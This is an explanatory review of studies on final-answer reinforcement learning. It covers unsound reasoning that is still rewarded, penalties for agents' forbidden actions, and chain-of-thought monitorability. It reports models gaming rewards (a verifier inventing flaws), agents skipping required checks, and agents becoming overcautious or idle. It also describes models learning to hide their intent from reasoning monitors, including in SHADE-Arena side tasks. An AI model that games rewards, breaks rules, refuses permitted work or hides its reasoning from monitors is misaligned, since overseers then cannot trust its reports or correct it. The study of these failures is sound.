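| Claim about what most people choose (used in training) | 63.6% | 80.0% |
| Claim from an authority | 68.5% | 72.9% |
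| Irrelevant information | 40.6% | 79.7% |
| Order of the options | 38.6% | 36.4% |

The training generalised to other misleading text but not to the order of the options. In a sample of 50 responses, the share with an explicit check of the reasoning rose from 45% to 91%. Of the responses from a model fine-tuned on worked examples with the same claims, 89% mentioned thinking independently but only 12% included a check of the reasoning. Wang and colleagues did not report these counts for the model trained on accuracy alone, so the rise in checking may come from reinforcement learning in general rather than the penalty.

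## Correct answers reached by unsound reasoning

When a response ends in the right answer, a final-answer reward makes everything in it more likely, including mistakes that happened not to matter and steps that contributed nothing. Whether this harms a model's reasoning depends on how often unsound reasoning reaches the right answer.

### Two mistakes that cancel

Suppose a model has to count the multiples of 4 between 10 and 50. A sound method is to divide 50 by 4 and round down, which gives 12 multiples up to 50, then divide 9 by 4 and round down, which gives 2 multiples below 10. The answer is 12 − 2 = 10. A model that wrongly rounds up both times gets 13 − 3, which is also 10.

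| Multiples up to 50 | Multiples below 10 | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (right) | 2 (right) | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 13 (wrong) | 3 (wrong) | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 13 (wrong) | 2 (right) | 11 | 0 | −1 |
| 12 (right) | 3 (wrong) | 9 | 0 | −1 |

The response with two mistakes gets the same advantage as the sound one, while the responses with one mistake get −1. Each rounding, correct or incorrect, appears once with a positive advantage and once with a negative one. The model therefore learns to round the same way both times, but not which way is correct. Only a different question, such as how many multiples of 4 there are up to 50, would reveal that it rounds the wrong way.

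Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, work out when such errors average out. Let s be the share of responses with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning ends in the right answer, β the same chance for unsound reasoning, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group, the average advantages are

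sound: (1 − s)(α − β)/σ

unsound: −s(α − β)/σ.

Training therefore favours sound reasoning whenever α is greater than β. If 30% of responses are sound, α is 0.9 and β is 0.2, the averages are 1.00 for sound responses and −0.43 for unsound ones. About a third of the correct responses come from unsound reasoning. Training reinforces each of these, but the unsound responses that fail outweigh them.

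If β is 0.85 instead, the averages shrink to 0.10 and −0.04, so training favours sound reasoning only slightly. If β exceeds α, training favours unsound reasoning. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this can occur when a base model's bias happens to produce right answers.

### Answers the model may already know

A model can recall answers from memory, and so often be correct even when its reasoning is unsound. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 9,000 mathematics problems with a final-answer reward. Four annotators then read its responses to 170 competition problems and sorted those with correct answers but flawed reasoning into six types.

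| Type of flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Finds 9/20 instead of 7/22 when the question asks for numerator plus denominator, which is 29 either way | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then asserts the rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle Steps | Writes the correct value after confused working, with no derivation | 21 |
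| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
| Irrelevant errors | Finds x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Some of these errors are much worse than others. A proof that fails to check that x is not zero would lose marks, but its method may still be right, whereas a Miracle Step gives the reader no method.

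To find out where the Miracle Steps came from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without working and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems where the model's solution had Miracle Steps and 63% of those where it had other flaws. On the AIME, 64 random guesses would include the right answer 6.4% of the time. Mang and colleagues think the model memorised some answers during pre-training, but they acknowledge that their evidence is only correlational. The model may also have used clues in the question to narrow the range of possible answers.

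Mang and colleagues' remedy scores the whole solution, unlike the scorers that rate each step. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, wrote a ten-point rubric for each training problem, which gave points for the strategy, the calculations and the logical link to the conclusion, and had to allow any valid method. Gemini also scored sample solutions, and the researchers used these scores to train a small Rubric Reward Model. This model reads the question, the rubric and the solution, writes an analysis, and gives a score from 0 to 10. The score replaced the answer check as the reward.

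With 1,024 attempts at each problem in the 2024 AIME, the model trained on final answers found at least one correct answer for 57.9% of the problems, and the model trained on rubrics did so for 83.9%. When only correct answers with reasoning approved by Gemini counted, the figures fell to 26.7% and 62.6%. Mang and colleagues could not separate the benefit of the rubrics from the benefit of having a strong model like Gemini supply them.

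Miracle Steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50, while irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the solutions were longer. These counts exclude flawed solutions that Gemini gave full marks, so they cover only flaws detectable with the rubrics. The human annotators found a smaller overall change, with flaws in 38% of the correct responses from the model trained on final answers and 33% of those from the other model. The other model also solved more problems. If the additional problems were harder, this comparison understates the improvement, because flaws are more common on hard problems. Across both models, the annotators found flaws in 14% of correct responses on MATH-500 and 53% on olympiad problems.

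### Reasoning that does no work

On some tasks, a model can find the answer without using its chain of thought. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how often this happens. Their first measure, causal importance, cuts the chain of thought off after each token and makes the model answer at once. If p_k is the probability of the model's final answer after k tokens and p_T is its probability after all T tokens, then

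causal importance = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T).

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. A model that gives its answer a probability of 90% throughout its reasoning scores 0. If the probability is 10% for the first half and 90% for the rest, the score is about 0.27 with base-2 logarithms.

The second measure, sufficiency, tests whether a reader can follow the reasoning to an answer. A program deletes the answer from the chain of thought, and GPT-4o-mini then tries to work it out twice, once with the question and once without. The score is 1 if the two results agree and 0 if they differ.

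Yu and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models and a Llama model on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection that includes number puzzles, geometry and matrix operations. They trained a separate copy of each model on each task and rewarded only the answer. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. On one puzzle, the Llama model eventually wrote only "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its prompt.

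These models had little need to reason on tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15. When Yu and colleagues trained the Qwen model to answer directly, it did about 5 points better on those tasks, on average, than the reasoning version. On the other tasks, the reasoning version did about 18 points better. A final-answer reward does not favor careful reasoning over an empty chain of thought when both succeed equally often.

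On the hardest problems in the MATH collection, however, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. In ReasoningGym, too, causal importance and sufficiency rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is sound. In one response to a MATH problem, the trained model finds the area of the region above y = |x| and below y = −|x| + 3. The region is a square with an area of 4.5, but the model describes a triangle with the wrong corners that happens to have the same area. A reader could follow this reasoning to the right answer, and the model may well have relied on it.

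The first of two remedies Yu and colleagues tested was to fine-tune the model on worked reasoning from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. On eight tasks where causal importance and sufficiency had both been close to zero, fine-tuning on 64 examples raised them to about 0.4 and about 0.65 respectively, and final accuracy was also higher. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar benefit. Partway through training, one model stopped reasoning but still received its format reward, while two models that had first learned from written reasoning kept producing coherent chains of reasoning.

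The second remedy added one of the two measures to the reward. This raised both measures without lowering accuracy, but it did not always produce sensible reasoning. One response from a model trained for causal importance fills two lists with arbitrary-looking numbers and takes its answer from them. Another, from a model trained for sufficiency, calculates one number and then gives a different one as the answer.

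### False statements along the way

Hallucination, in which a model presents false or invented claims as fact, is a related concern. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on three tests of factual accuracy, where higher scores mean fewer hallucinations. It concluded that reinforcement learning for reasoning makes hallucination much more common, but its results for four large models don't consistently support that conclusion.

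| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 53.0 | 45.2 | 59.0 | 62.4 |
| HaluEval-QA | 70.6 | 51.8 | 62.6 | 70.2 |
| HalluQA | 59.1 | 51.1 | 53.1 | 56.0 |

R1 did worse than V3 on all three tests, but OpenAI's reasoning model, o1, did better than GPT-4o on all three. The largest declines were in small models trained to imitate R1's responses, without reinforcement learning of their own. R1's training also included much more than a final-answer reward. The comparison therefore does not show that this reward caused the hallucinations.

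Li and Ng offer three explanations. When correct answers are rare, most updates are zero and a few are large, which makes learning unstable. The model must also keep its output varied to find correct answers, and more random output contains more false claims. Finally, a model that always gives the same wrong answer receives no signal to change.

The first and third explain why learning might stall, but not why a model would hallucinate more than before training. The second conflicts with evidence that this training often makes a model's output less varied. Rewarding faulty reasoning that happens to reach the correct answer seems a more direct explanation. Li and Ng examined 200 questions that V3 answered correctly and R1 did not, and traced most of R1's errors to incorrect reasoning steps. They suspect that rewards based only on the answer leave such steps uncorrected.

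Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization checks each sentence of the reasoning against passages from sources such as Wikipedia. A sentence scores 1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise. The method adds the average score to the reward for the answer. It also reverses a sentence's advantage when the sentence's score and the response's advantage have opposite signs. For example, a contradicted sentence gets −1 in a response with an advantage of 1, and a supported sentence gets 1 in a response with an advantage of −1.

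Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematics problems. The model's score rose from 38.2 to 58.4 on TruthfulQA, from 48.0 to 83.0 on HaluEval-QA and from 35.7 to 75.5 on MATH-500. The method also beat ordinary GRPO, trained on the same data, on MATH-500 and HaluEval-QA, the two benchmarks used for that comparison. It needs reliable evidence for each factual question. Under a similar reward, Nie and colleagues' models learned to pad their reasoning with true but useless sentences.

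### Whether sound reasoning becomes more common

Wen and colleagues tested their theory with CoT-Pass@K, a version of pass@k that also requires the chain of thought to be correct and complete. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged each chain several times. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with reinforcement learning in *DAPO*.

The base model caught up with the trained model on ordinary pass@k after enough attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found. But the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, even at 1,024 attempts, when the reasoning was also checked. The difference was unclear on MATH-500 and another competition set, where the base model solved most problems with sound reasoning within a few attempts. The trained model was no better on Minerva, which includes many physics questions.

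CoT-Pass@K can rise even if the reasoning behind correct answers gets worse. If accuracy rises from 10% to 50% while the share of correct responses with sound reasoning falls from 80% to 60%, CoT-Pass@1 still rises from 8% to 30%. Wen and colleagues therefore also tracked that share directly in their own training run. It rose from the first steps and kept rising slowly. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but many of those correct responses still contained flawed reasoning.

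Wen and colleagues' result is the best evidence that final-answer training can improve reasoning, but it relies on a small judge model. When Yue and colleagues read solutions to hard AIME problems themselves, their findings did not favour the trained model over its base. Base models often leave out steps, and Wen and colleagues' judge had to reject incomplete reasoning, so part of the gap between base and trained models may reflect how fully each writes out its work. Mang and colleagues' results do not contradict Wen's, because they compare final-answer training with rubric training rather than with the base model. Both kinds of training may have improved the reasoning.

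Two studies of the same half-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained with GRPO on the school maths problems in GSM8K, suggest opposite conclusions. In *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) found that final-answer training reduced errors in the reasoning behind correct answers. They caution that an argument can be invalid even when its steps contain no obvious errors. GPT-4o, which they used as the judge, correctly identified the type of error in only 57.8% of a set of human-labelled responses.

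Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, instead found that the share of logically valid responses fell from 56% to 40% after final-answer training, a difference of seven responses on the only 45 questions they checked. A reward for matching the steps of a reference solution produced more correct answers (63.7% against 53.8%), but only 22% of responses were logically valid. Mixing the two rewards, with 90% of the weight on the steps, produced 60% valid responses.

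*Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) found a clearer decline with questions about images. In one example, the reasoning arrives at −11 but the boxed answer is 10, which is correct, so the response receives the full reward. Final-answer training raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 49.0% to 53.6%, but the share of answers that were both correct and consistent with their reasoning barely changed, from 47.3% to 47.4%.

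| Study | Questions | What counts as success | After final-answer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | AIME | Correct answer, with correct and complete reasoning | Higher for every k up to 1,024 |
| Samineni and colleagues | School mathematics | No errors in the reasoning behind a correct answer | Higher |
| Palandye and colleagues | School mathematics | Logically valid reasoning | 56% → 40% |
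| Jia and colleagues | Images | Reasoning that matches the answer, among correct responses | 96% → 88% |
| Yu and colleagues | Hardest MATH problems | Reasoning sufficient to find the answer | 23% → 42% |
| Yu and colleagues | ReasoningGym | The same | Lower on 17 of 40 tasks |

Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of denominator. Jia and colleagues' rate does not change when calculated over all responses, but it declines when calculated over only the correct ones. The tasks also differ in how much they require reasoning. On hard AIME and MATH problems, careful work greatly improves the chance of a correct answer, so α is well above β. On many ReasoningGym tasks, the model did as well without reasoning. The results broadly fit Wen and colleagues' condition, but none of these studies measured α and β directly.

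### Preferring the sounder of two correct answers

Jia and colleagues' remedy keeps the answer check and adds a judge model that compares all the correct responses to a question and ranks their reasoning, with ties allowed. If three correct responses are ranked first, second and third, they receive rewards of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5, while wrong responses receive 0. A poorly reasoned correct answer therefore always receives a higher reward than a wrong one, although it can still get a negative advantage if every response in the group is correct.

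This reward raised accuracy to 55.9%, or 54.7% when only answers that matched their reasoning counted. When the judge scored each response separately, the same two figures were 53.8% and 52.3%. Adding the average score from a trained step scorer gave 49.1% and 46.8%, no better than the model before training.

A proof has no final answer to check, so a grader must judge the reasoning directly. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs and approve proofs with obvious flaws. The researchers used mathematicians' scores to train a verifier to score proofs 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, the verifier could earn its full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws it reported. Like a model trained on final answers, it could be rewarded for a correct result reached by unsound reasoning. The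 researchers therefore trained a second verifier to check whether the reported flaws were real, and made its assessment part of the first verifier's reward. The average quality of the first verifier's analyses, as rated by the second, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were no less accurate.

The verifier's score then became the main reward for a model that writes proofs. The model was also rewarded for assessing its own proofs accurately, so identifying a flaw in a proof earned a higher reward than claiming the flawed proof was correct. Using a lot of computation per problem, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to the mathematicians who marked its proofs.

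## Penalties for forbidden actions

A language model acting as an agent, for example by running commands or making phone calls, can do something forbidden while completing its task. A final-answer reward cannot teach the agent to follow a rule if breaking it has no effect on the chance of success or increases it. The case for an intermediate penalty is strongest for such rules.

### Requirements that don't affect success

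Suppose an agent phones companies to settle customers' billing disputes. It has to complete a company's authentication procedure before discussing an account, and it must not call outside business hours. Its final-answer reward is 1 if it settles the dispute and 0 otherwise. If it settles 60% of disputes whether or not it authenticates, this reward does not train it to authenticate. If it settles 70% when it skips authentication, the reward trains it to skip.

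A deduction of more than 0.1 for skipping authentication reverses that preference. The operator would rather settle fewer disputes than have the model skip authentication. A large enough penalty can also make a model give up its most accurate way of solving a mathematics problem, which lowers accuracy for no benefit if nobody objected to the method itself.

In *Near-Miss*, Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) measured how often an outcome check misses a skipped step. They ran six language models as airline agents on 50 simulated customer-service tasks, four times each. In one task, a customer asks to cancel a booking and says it was made that morning. The airline allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. Some agents cancelled without looking up the booking date, which still leaves the database correct if the customer told the truth. In 8% to 17% of the runs that used a tool for changing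 bookings, the agent skipped a required check and still reached the correct final state.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) found violations in 27% to 78% of successful runs on a related benchmark in *Beyond Task Completion*, but they also counted false statements to customers as violations and used GPT-5 as the judge. Some violations are trivial. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports 11 cases in which an agent did arithmetic itself instead of calling a required calculator, and the sum was right in the example it gives.

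### A reward for each action

Li and Shi's method, RLVP, keeps the final-answer reward and adds a fixed program that checks every action. The check uses the action and the situation just before it, not the chain of thought. If the action breaks a rule, such as calling before authentication, its tokens receive −λ. If it fulfils a duty, such as completing authentication, its tokens receive +β.

The trainer normalises the outcome rewards and the rule rewards separately, then combines them. Suppose an attempt settles the dispute without authentication and gets an advantage of 1 for the outcome, while the rules give the forbidden call −1.5 and the other actions about 0. With equal weights, the call's tokens end up at −0.5 and the rest stay near 1, so training discourages that one call and reinforces the rest of the attempt. Deducting the penalty from the total reward would lower every token's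 advantage equally.

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) also recommends separate normalisation. Without it, even a reward with a small weight can dominate training. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes a run that collapsed even though the weight of its additional reward had already fallen to about 0.07.

Li and Shi also start training with a few scripted demonstrations of compliant behaviour, and they phase out the rule rewards once the agent reliably complies. This is safe if violations don't affect success. But if the agent settles more disputes by skipping authentication, further training on outcomes alone would favour skipping it again.

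### Fewer violations, but few successes

Li and Shi first tested RLVP on simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks. The rules included checking a precondition before acting and not repeating a request that had just been refused. Agents trained only on outcomes solved the tasks but broke a rule in nearly every attempt. Agents trained with RLVP completed nearly every attempt without breaking a rule, and their success rate stayed high. The agents took about as many actions as before, and the result held for models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

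The more realistic test used TerminalBench, where an agent completes tasks by running real commands in an isolated computer environment. The rules penalised destructive commands, such as those that delete a database. Li and Shi trained Qwen3-4B five times with each reward.

| Average per attempt | RLVP | Final-answer reward only |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 0.097 ± 0.060 | 0.122 ± 0.076 |
| Violations | 0.66 ± 0.63 | 3.71 ± 0.52 |
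| Productive actions | about 13 | about 4 |

Violations fell by more than four fifths while productive actions roughly tripled, so the agent did not become safer by doing less. The effect on success is much less certain because both success rates are close to zero and vary a lot between runs. Li and Shi call the two rates statistically equal, but a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 12 points, which would be nearly all of the model's success, to a gain of 7. They acknowledge that a more capable model still has to be tested.

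None of their experiments involved live phone calls, although such calls are the paper's main example. Li works at Pine AI, whose product makes calls and handles customer-service tasks for its users, so the company has a commercial interest in the method. According to the paper, a coding agent, Claude Code, ran the experiments and wrote the paper under the authors' direction.

### Why an agent may learn to do nothing

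Penalties for breaking rules can teach an agent to do nothing, because an agent that does nothing breaks no rules. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 30% of its attempts and loses 0.5 each time. With no other reward, acting earns −0.15 on average and doing nothing earns 0, so training favours doing nothing. If success earns 1 and the agent succeeds 40% of the time, acting earns 0.25 on average, so training favours acting. But if the agent succeeds only 5% of the time, acting earns −0.10, and training favours doing nothing again. The risk is greatest on hard tasks, because when every attempt in a group fails, their rewards differ only because of the penalties.

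Li and Shi call this the inaction trap. They showed it with Qwen3-30B on theorem proving, where a proof checker accepts or rejects each step. When the reward consisted only of a penalty for rejected steps, the success rate fell to essentially zero in all three runs. When they added a reward for progress, two runs still collapsed and the third reached a 100% success rate. Three reward designs without a penalty kept working in every run.

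This experiment penalised mistakes rather than forbidden actions. A model learning to prove theorems has to risk mistakes, but a phone agent does not have to call at night. Li and Shi do not describe a run that combined this penalty with a plain reward for finished proofs, so the experiment shows that a penalty alone fails but does not show whether adding a final-answer reward would prevent the collapse.

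Airline experiments with Qwen3-4B suggest that penalizing forbidden actions may not improve on the final-answer reward alone. When training included general rules, such as confirming before making a change, the agent stopped making the changes that customers needed within a few rounds. Rules taken from the airline's own policy, such as looking up a reservation before modifying it, avoided this problem but never beat the final-answer reward on average. In one comparison, the average reward during training rose from 0.09 to 0.50 with the final-answer reward alone and from 0.10 to 0.35 with policy rules added. Breaking these rules often makes the task fail, so the final-answer reward already discourages it.

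### Four design rules

Li and Shi draw four rules from these results:

1. Penalise a specific action that a program can recognise, never a lack of progress. The easiest way to avoid unproductive steps is to take no steps.
2. Keep the final-answer reward as the agent's main reason to act.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the compliant action. A penalty makes calls without authentication rarer, while the credit makes authentication more common.
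4. Make sure the agent sometimes performs the compliant action early in training, and that it cannot earn the credit by faking compliance.

Li and Shi tested these ideas on the controlled tasks by adding parts of the recipe in stages, with five runs per version. Penalties without the credits and demonstrations did not reliably produce both success and compliance, whereas the full recipe did. They do not describe a run that combined the demonstrations with only a final-answer reward, so the demonstrations may account for part of the improvement.

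In another experiment, which resembles the authentication example, the agent had to read an access-control file and request permission before changing a protected file. If it skipped either step, the computer reported success but changed nothing. The untrained model never read the access-control file, even when the prompt contained the rule. Every method that relied only on rewards failed completely, because rewards cannot reinforce an action the agent never tries. After a single demonstration, the agent succeeded on every test task.

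The warning about faked compliance is based on comparing a fixed rule with a judge. Li and Shi used a 1.7-billion-parameter model as both the agent and the judge of its violations. The judge caught every violation, and 94% of the actions it flagged were real violations, but the agent trained with it still averaged 0.94 violations per attempt and never succeeded. With the fixed rule, the agent averaged 0.38 violations per attempt and had a success rate of 0.33 ± 0.47. Li and Shi call the rule decisive in all three runs, but one complete success and two complete failures would produce exactly that success rate and spread.

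### Independent tests

*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) provides a better-controlled test of whether rules help. Its agents handled banking, travel and office tasks while reading material in which an attacker had planted instructions. A program derived from a written security policy identified forbidden actions, such as paying a recipient the user had never mentioned.

Yu trained Qwen3-8B on pairs of its own attempts at the same task, instead of using the kind of reinforcement learning in RLVP. For each pair, training made a successful attempt without violations more likely and a rejected attempt less likely. The versions in the table differ in how Yu chose the rejected attempts. The figures for trained models are averages over three runs on new tasks.

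| Rejected attempts | Attempts with a violation | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 37.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| Failures without violations | 31.9% | 6.5% | 41.0% |
| Any failures | 20.2% | 1.2% | 45.1% |
| Attempts with violations | 10.3% | 0.5% | 39.9% |

The violations carried useful information. Choosing rejected attempts that broke a rule, rather than any failed attempts, halved the agent's violation rate but lowered its task completion rate by 5 points.

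Part of the improvement came from the agent avoiding whole tools. Payments that the rules allowed fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 attempts. In one run, success on travel tasks that required a change fell from 64.3% to zero. Yu argues that the training data must show an action in both permitted and forbidden situations, or the agent will learn to avoid it altogether. That was not always enough, since the agent stopped creating calendar events in the travel tasks although the data contained 25 legitimate examples.

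A success rate can hide such inaction. On simulated airline tasks, an agent trained on similar pairs made no changes in 60 attempts but still completed 31.7% of the tasks, compared with 21.7% for the released model. *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that the correct response to some of the benchmark's tasks is to refuse. *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tries to prevent excessive caution by requiring the agent to seek confirmation for ambiguous requests that involve sensitive tools, but to act directly on harmless ones.

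In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, which many of the mathematics experiments also used. Half of the reward measured how well the model followed rules about which tools to call and in what order. The rest depended on the answer and on similarity to a reference solution. On 39 tasks with unfamiliar procedures, accuracy rose from 7.7% to 46.2% and the compliance score from 0.63 to 0.80. They did not train a model on answers alone, so it is unknown how much rewarding compliance contributed to these gains. The tools performed simple arithmetic, and the agent found the answer by following the procedure, so the experiment provides little evidence about rules that don't affect success.

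### Exceptions the designer did not foresee

DeepSeek-AI's worry about human-defined reasoning patterns applies less to these rules. A ban on calls at night does not restrict how the agent plans the call, checks its work or changes its approach. The designer does not have to know what good reasoning looks like, but still has to foresee when the forbidden action would be legitimate, such as when a customer asks for a call at 9 p.m. or a bank's fraud line is open all night.

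Yu's results show how easily a rule can miss such exceptions. The program flagged violations in 71 successful training attempts, but in 26 of them it had flagged something the user had asked for. For instance, a rule against paying anyone the user has not named could block an agent told to pay the bill in an attached file. Using a language model to interpret the rules does not remove the problem. The checker in *PolicyGuard* (2026) rejected "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment" as a confirmation because it read the requirement too literally.

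Rules can also be too narrow. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows in which every action passes its own check but the actions together break the policy. If an agent may refund up to $100 without approval, five refunds of $80 to the same customer satisfy a rule that applies to each refund separately. A penalty based on that rule would not stop the agent from learning to get around the limit this way.

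Yu recommends first running the rules on the untrained model's attempts to check whether they flag any action that a user requested. This takes little compute and would have exposed the 26 mistaken flags. However, it can reveal only the wrongly flagged actions that the untrained model already takes. If the agent discovers a new, legitimate approach later in training, the penalty may suppress it before anyone notices.

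A designer can also use the same program to block forbidden actions after training. In Yu's tests, blocking alone stopped the successful attacks but reduced the share of tasks completed from 35.5% to 32.2%. Training the model on the rules before blocking reduced the share of attempts in which the program had to intervene from 39.2% to 8.8%. But if a rule turns out to be wrong, a designer who trained on it may have to retrain the model as well as correct the program.

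## Penalties on the content of written reasoning

A rule about forbidden actions applies only after a model has acted. A developer could try to intervene earlier by having a grader read the chain of thought and deduct reward when the model writes about cheating or deceiving someone. Many safety researchers oppose this because they want to read the chain of thought to learn what a model intends, and training a model to write acceptable reasoning may make that reasoning less informative.

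In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue for reading models' written reasoning to look for misbehaviour. This misses some misbehaviour, as every known method of oversight does, but they consider it promising enough to use alongside the others. They also warn that monitorability may be fragile, and recommend that developers of the most advanced models consider how their decisions affect it.

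### Two ways to avoid a deduction

Suppose a grader deducts 0.2 whenever a response to a multiple-choice question includes an admission of guessing. Two responses are correct guesses, but only one includes the admission, so it earns 0.8 and the other earns 1. In a group of two, normalisation turns these rewards into advantages of −1 and 1, so training discourages the admission but not the guess.

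If a grader deducts points when a model's reasoning admits to a guess, the model can avoid the deduction by working out the answer or by leaving out the admission. When it cannot solve the question, it can still leave out the admission, so the grader would see fewer admitted guesses while the model guessed as often as before. A penalty on a forbidden action is harder to escape by omission, because the checker examines the action regardless of what the model wrote about it. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising suspect reasoning did not stop most of the misbehaviour and taught models to hide their intent.

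The chain of thought can still be informative on hard tasks, because a model can do only limited computation for each token, and a long series of dependent steps generally has to pass through the text. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete and accurate account of its reasoning. But it expects that Mythos Preview does not do sophisticated step-by-step reasoning about a topic without writing about it. Anthropic also found that replacing the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase did not hurt the model's performance, which suggests that the model was not storing information in the exact wording. Some misconduct, such as subtly underperforming on a test, may need little reasoning and so leave no trace in the text.

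### When rewards for text and output conflict

Only some rewards on the chain of thought encourage concealment. To predict which ones do, researchers have split the total reward into an output reward, which depends only on the model's final output, and a text reward, which depends only on the chain of thought. The output reward favours whatever computation leads to a good output, while the text reward favours certain words. The researchers assume that a model's reasoning starts out transparent, then consider whether words that earn a high text reward can still describe the computation that earns a high output reward.

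The text reward and the output reward conflict if the words that earn the text reward cannot describe the computation that earns the output reward. For example, the output reward may favour guessing on a question the model cannot solve, while the text reward favours not mentioning the guess. The rewards are independent if the words can still describe the computation, as with a rule to write everything in capitals, since a model can admit to a guess in capitals. The rewards are aligned if earning the text reward makes the model do work that also improves its output, as accurate scores for sound steps should.

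The researchers tested these predictions on two tasks. In one, the model tracks the state of a coin through a series of flips, and a monitor looks for reasoning about the coin. In the other, the model writes code, and the monitor looks for reasoning about inserting a back door. A length penalty conflicted with the output reward in the coin task, because the model abbreviated its working so much that a reader couldn't be sure what it was tracking.

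| Text and output rewards | Example of a text reward | Predicted monitorability | Measured monitorability |
|---|---|---|---|
| In conflict | A length penalty that forces ambiguous abbreviations | Lower | Fell sharply |
| Independent | A rule to write in capitals | Unchanged | Stayed high |
| Aligned | A reward for sound steps | Higher | Stayed high |

Conflicting rewards were also much harder to increase through training than the others. This may explain why no concealment was observed in some earlier experiments that put training pressure on the reasoning.

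The results support the main prediction, that conflict between the rewards reduces monitorability, better than they support the claim that aligned rewards improve it. To use the framework, a developer must also know which computation the output reward favours. If a test suite has an unnoticed flaw, the developer may classify a text reward as independent when it conflicts with the output reward. Step scores are aligned only if the model cannot earn them with empty steps, as Gao and colleagues' model did.

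### Anthropic's exposed reasoning

Anthropic and OpenAI both try to keep graders from seeing the chain of thought during training, and in 2026 both disclosed that they had failed. In its April report, Anthropic describes a technical error that let the code computing the reward read the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. In some cases a preference model, which is trained to judge the quality of responses, read the reasoning, so the reasoning could influence the reward. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the report gives no percentages for them. Anthropic did not know whether the error had changed Mythos Preview's reasoning much, but thought it might have affected the model's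 ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets.

Similar failures had happened before. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a review by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, lists an earlier, separate error in Opus 4.6's training. It exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples to graders, mostly near the end of training. Graders had also seen the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid this.

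Redwood Research thinks that someone who read 100 random inputs to the reward code, knowing what to look for, would probably have caught the larger error. If an error affects 8% of episodes, the chance that a random sample of 100 misses it is 0.92^100, or about one in 4,000. If it affects 0.01% of episodes, the same sample has only a 1% chance of including an example. An automatic test could check a larger sample by changing only the chain of thought in each response and seeing whether the reward changes. Redwood estimates that a reasonably reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up.

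Anthropic later found more leaks. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) quotes estimates from the company's August report of the share of training episodes with exposed reasoning: 0.2% for Opus 4.6, 5.1% for Mythos Preview, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, 0.27% for Opus 4.8, and 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The figure for Mythos Preview is below April's 8%, perhaps because the new estimates count only episodes that the model was trained on. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, treats all the estimates as minimums because Anthropic admits that it repeatedly thought it had fixed nearly all the leaks and then found others.

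According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic now believes the exposure substantially damaged Mythos Preview's monitorability. The evidence comes from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Anthropic did not find that the model's reasoning had become less faithful.

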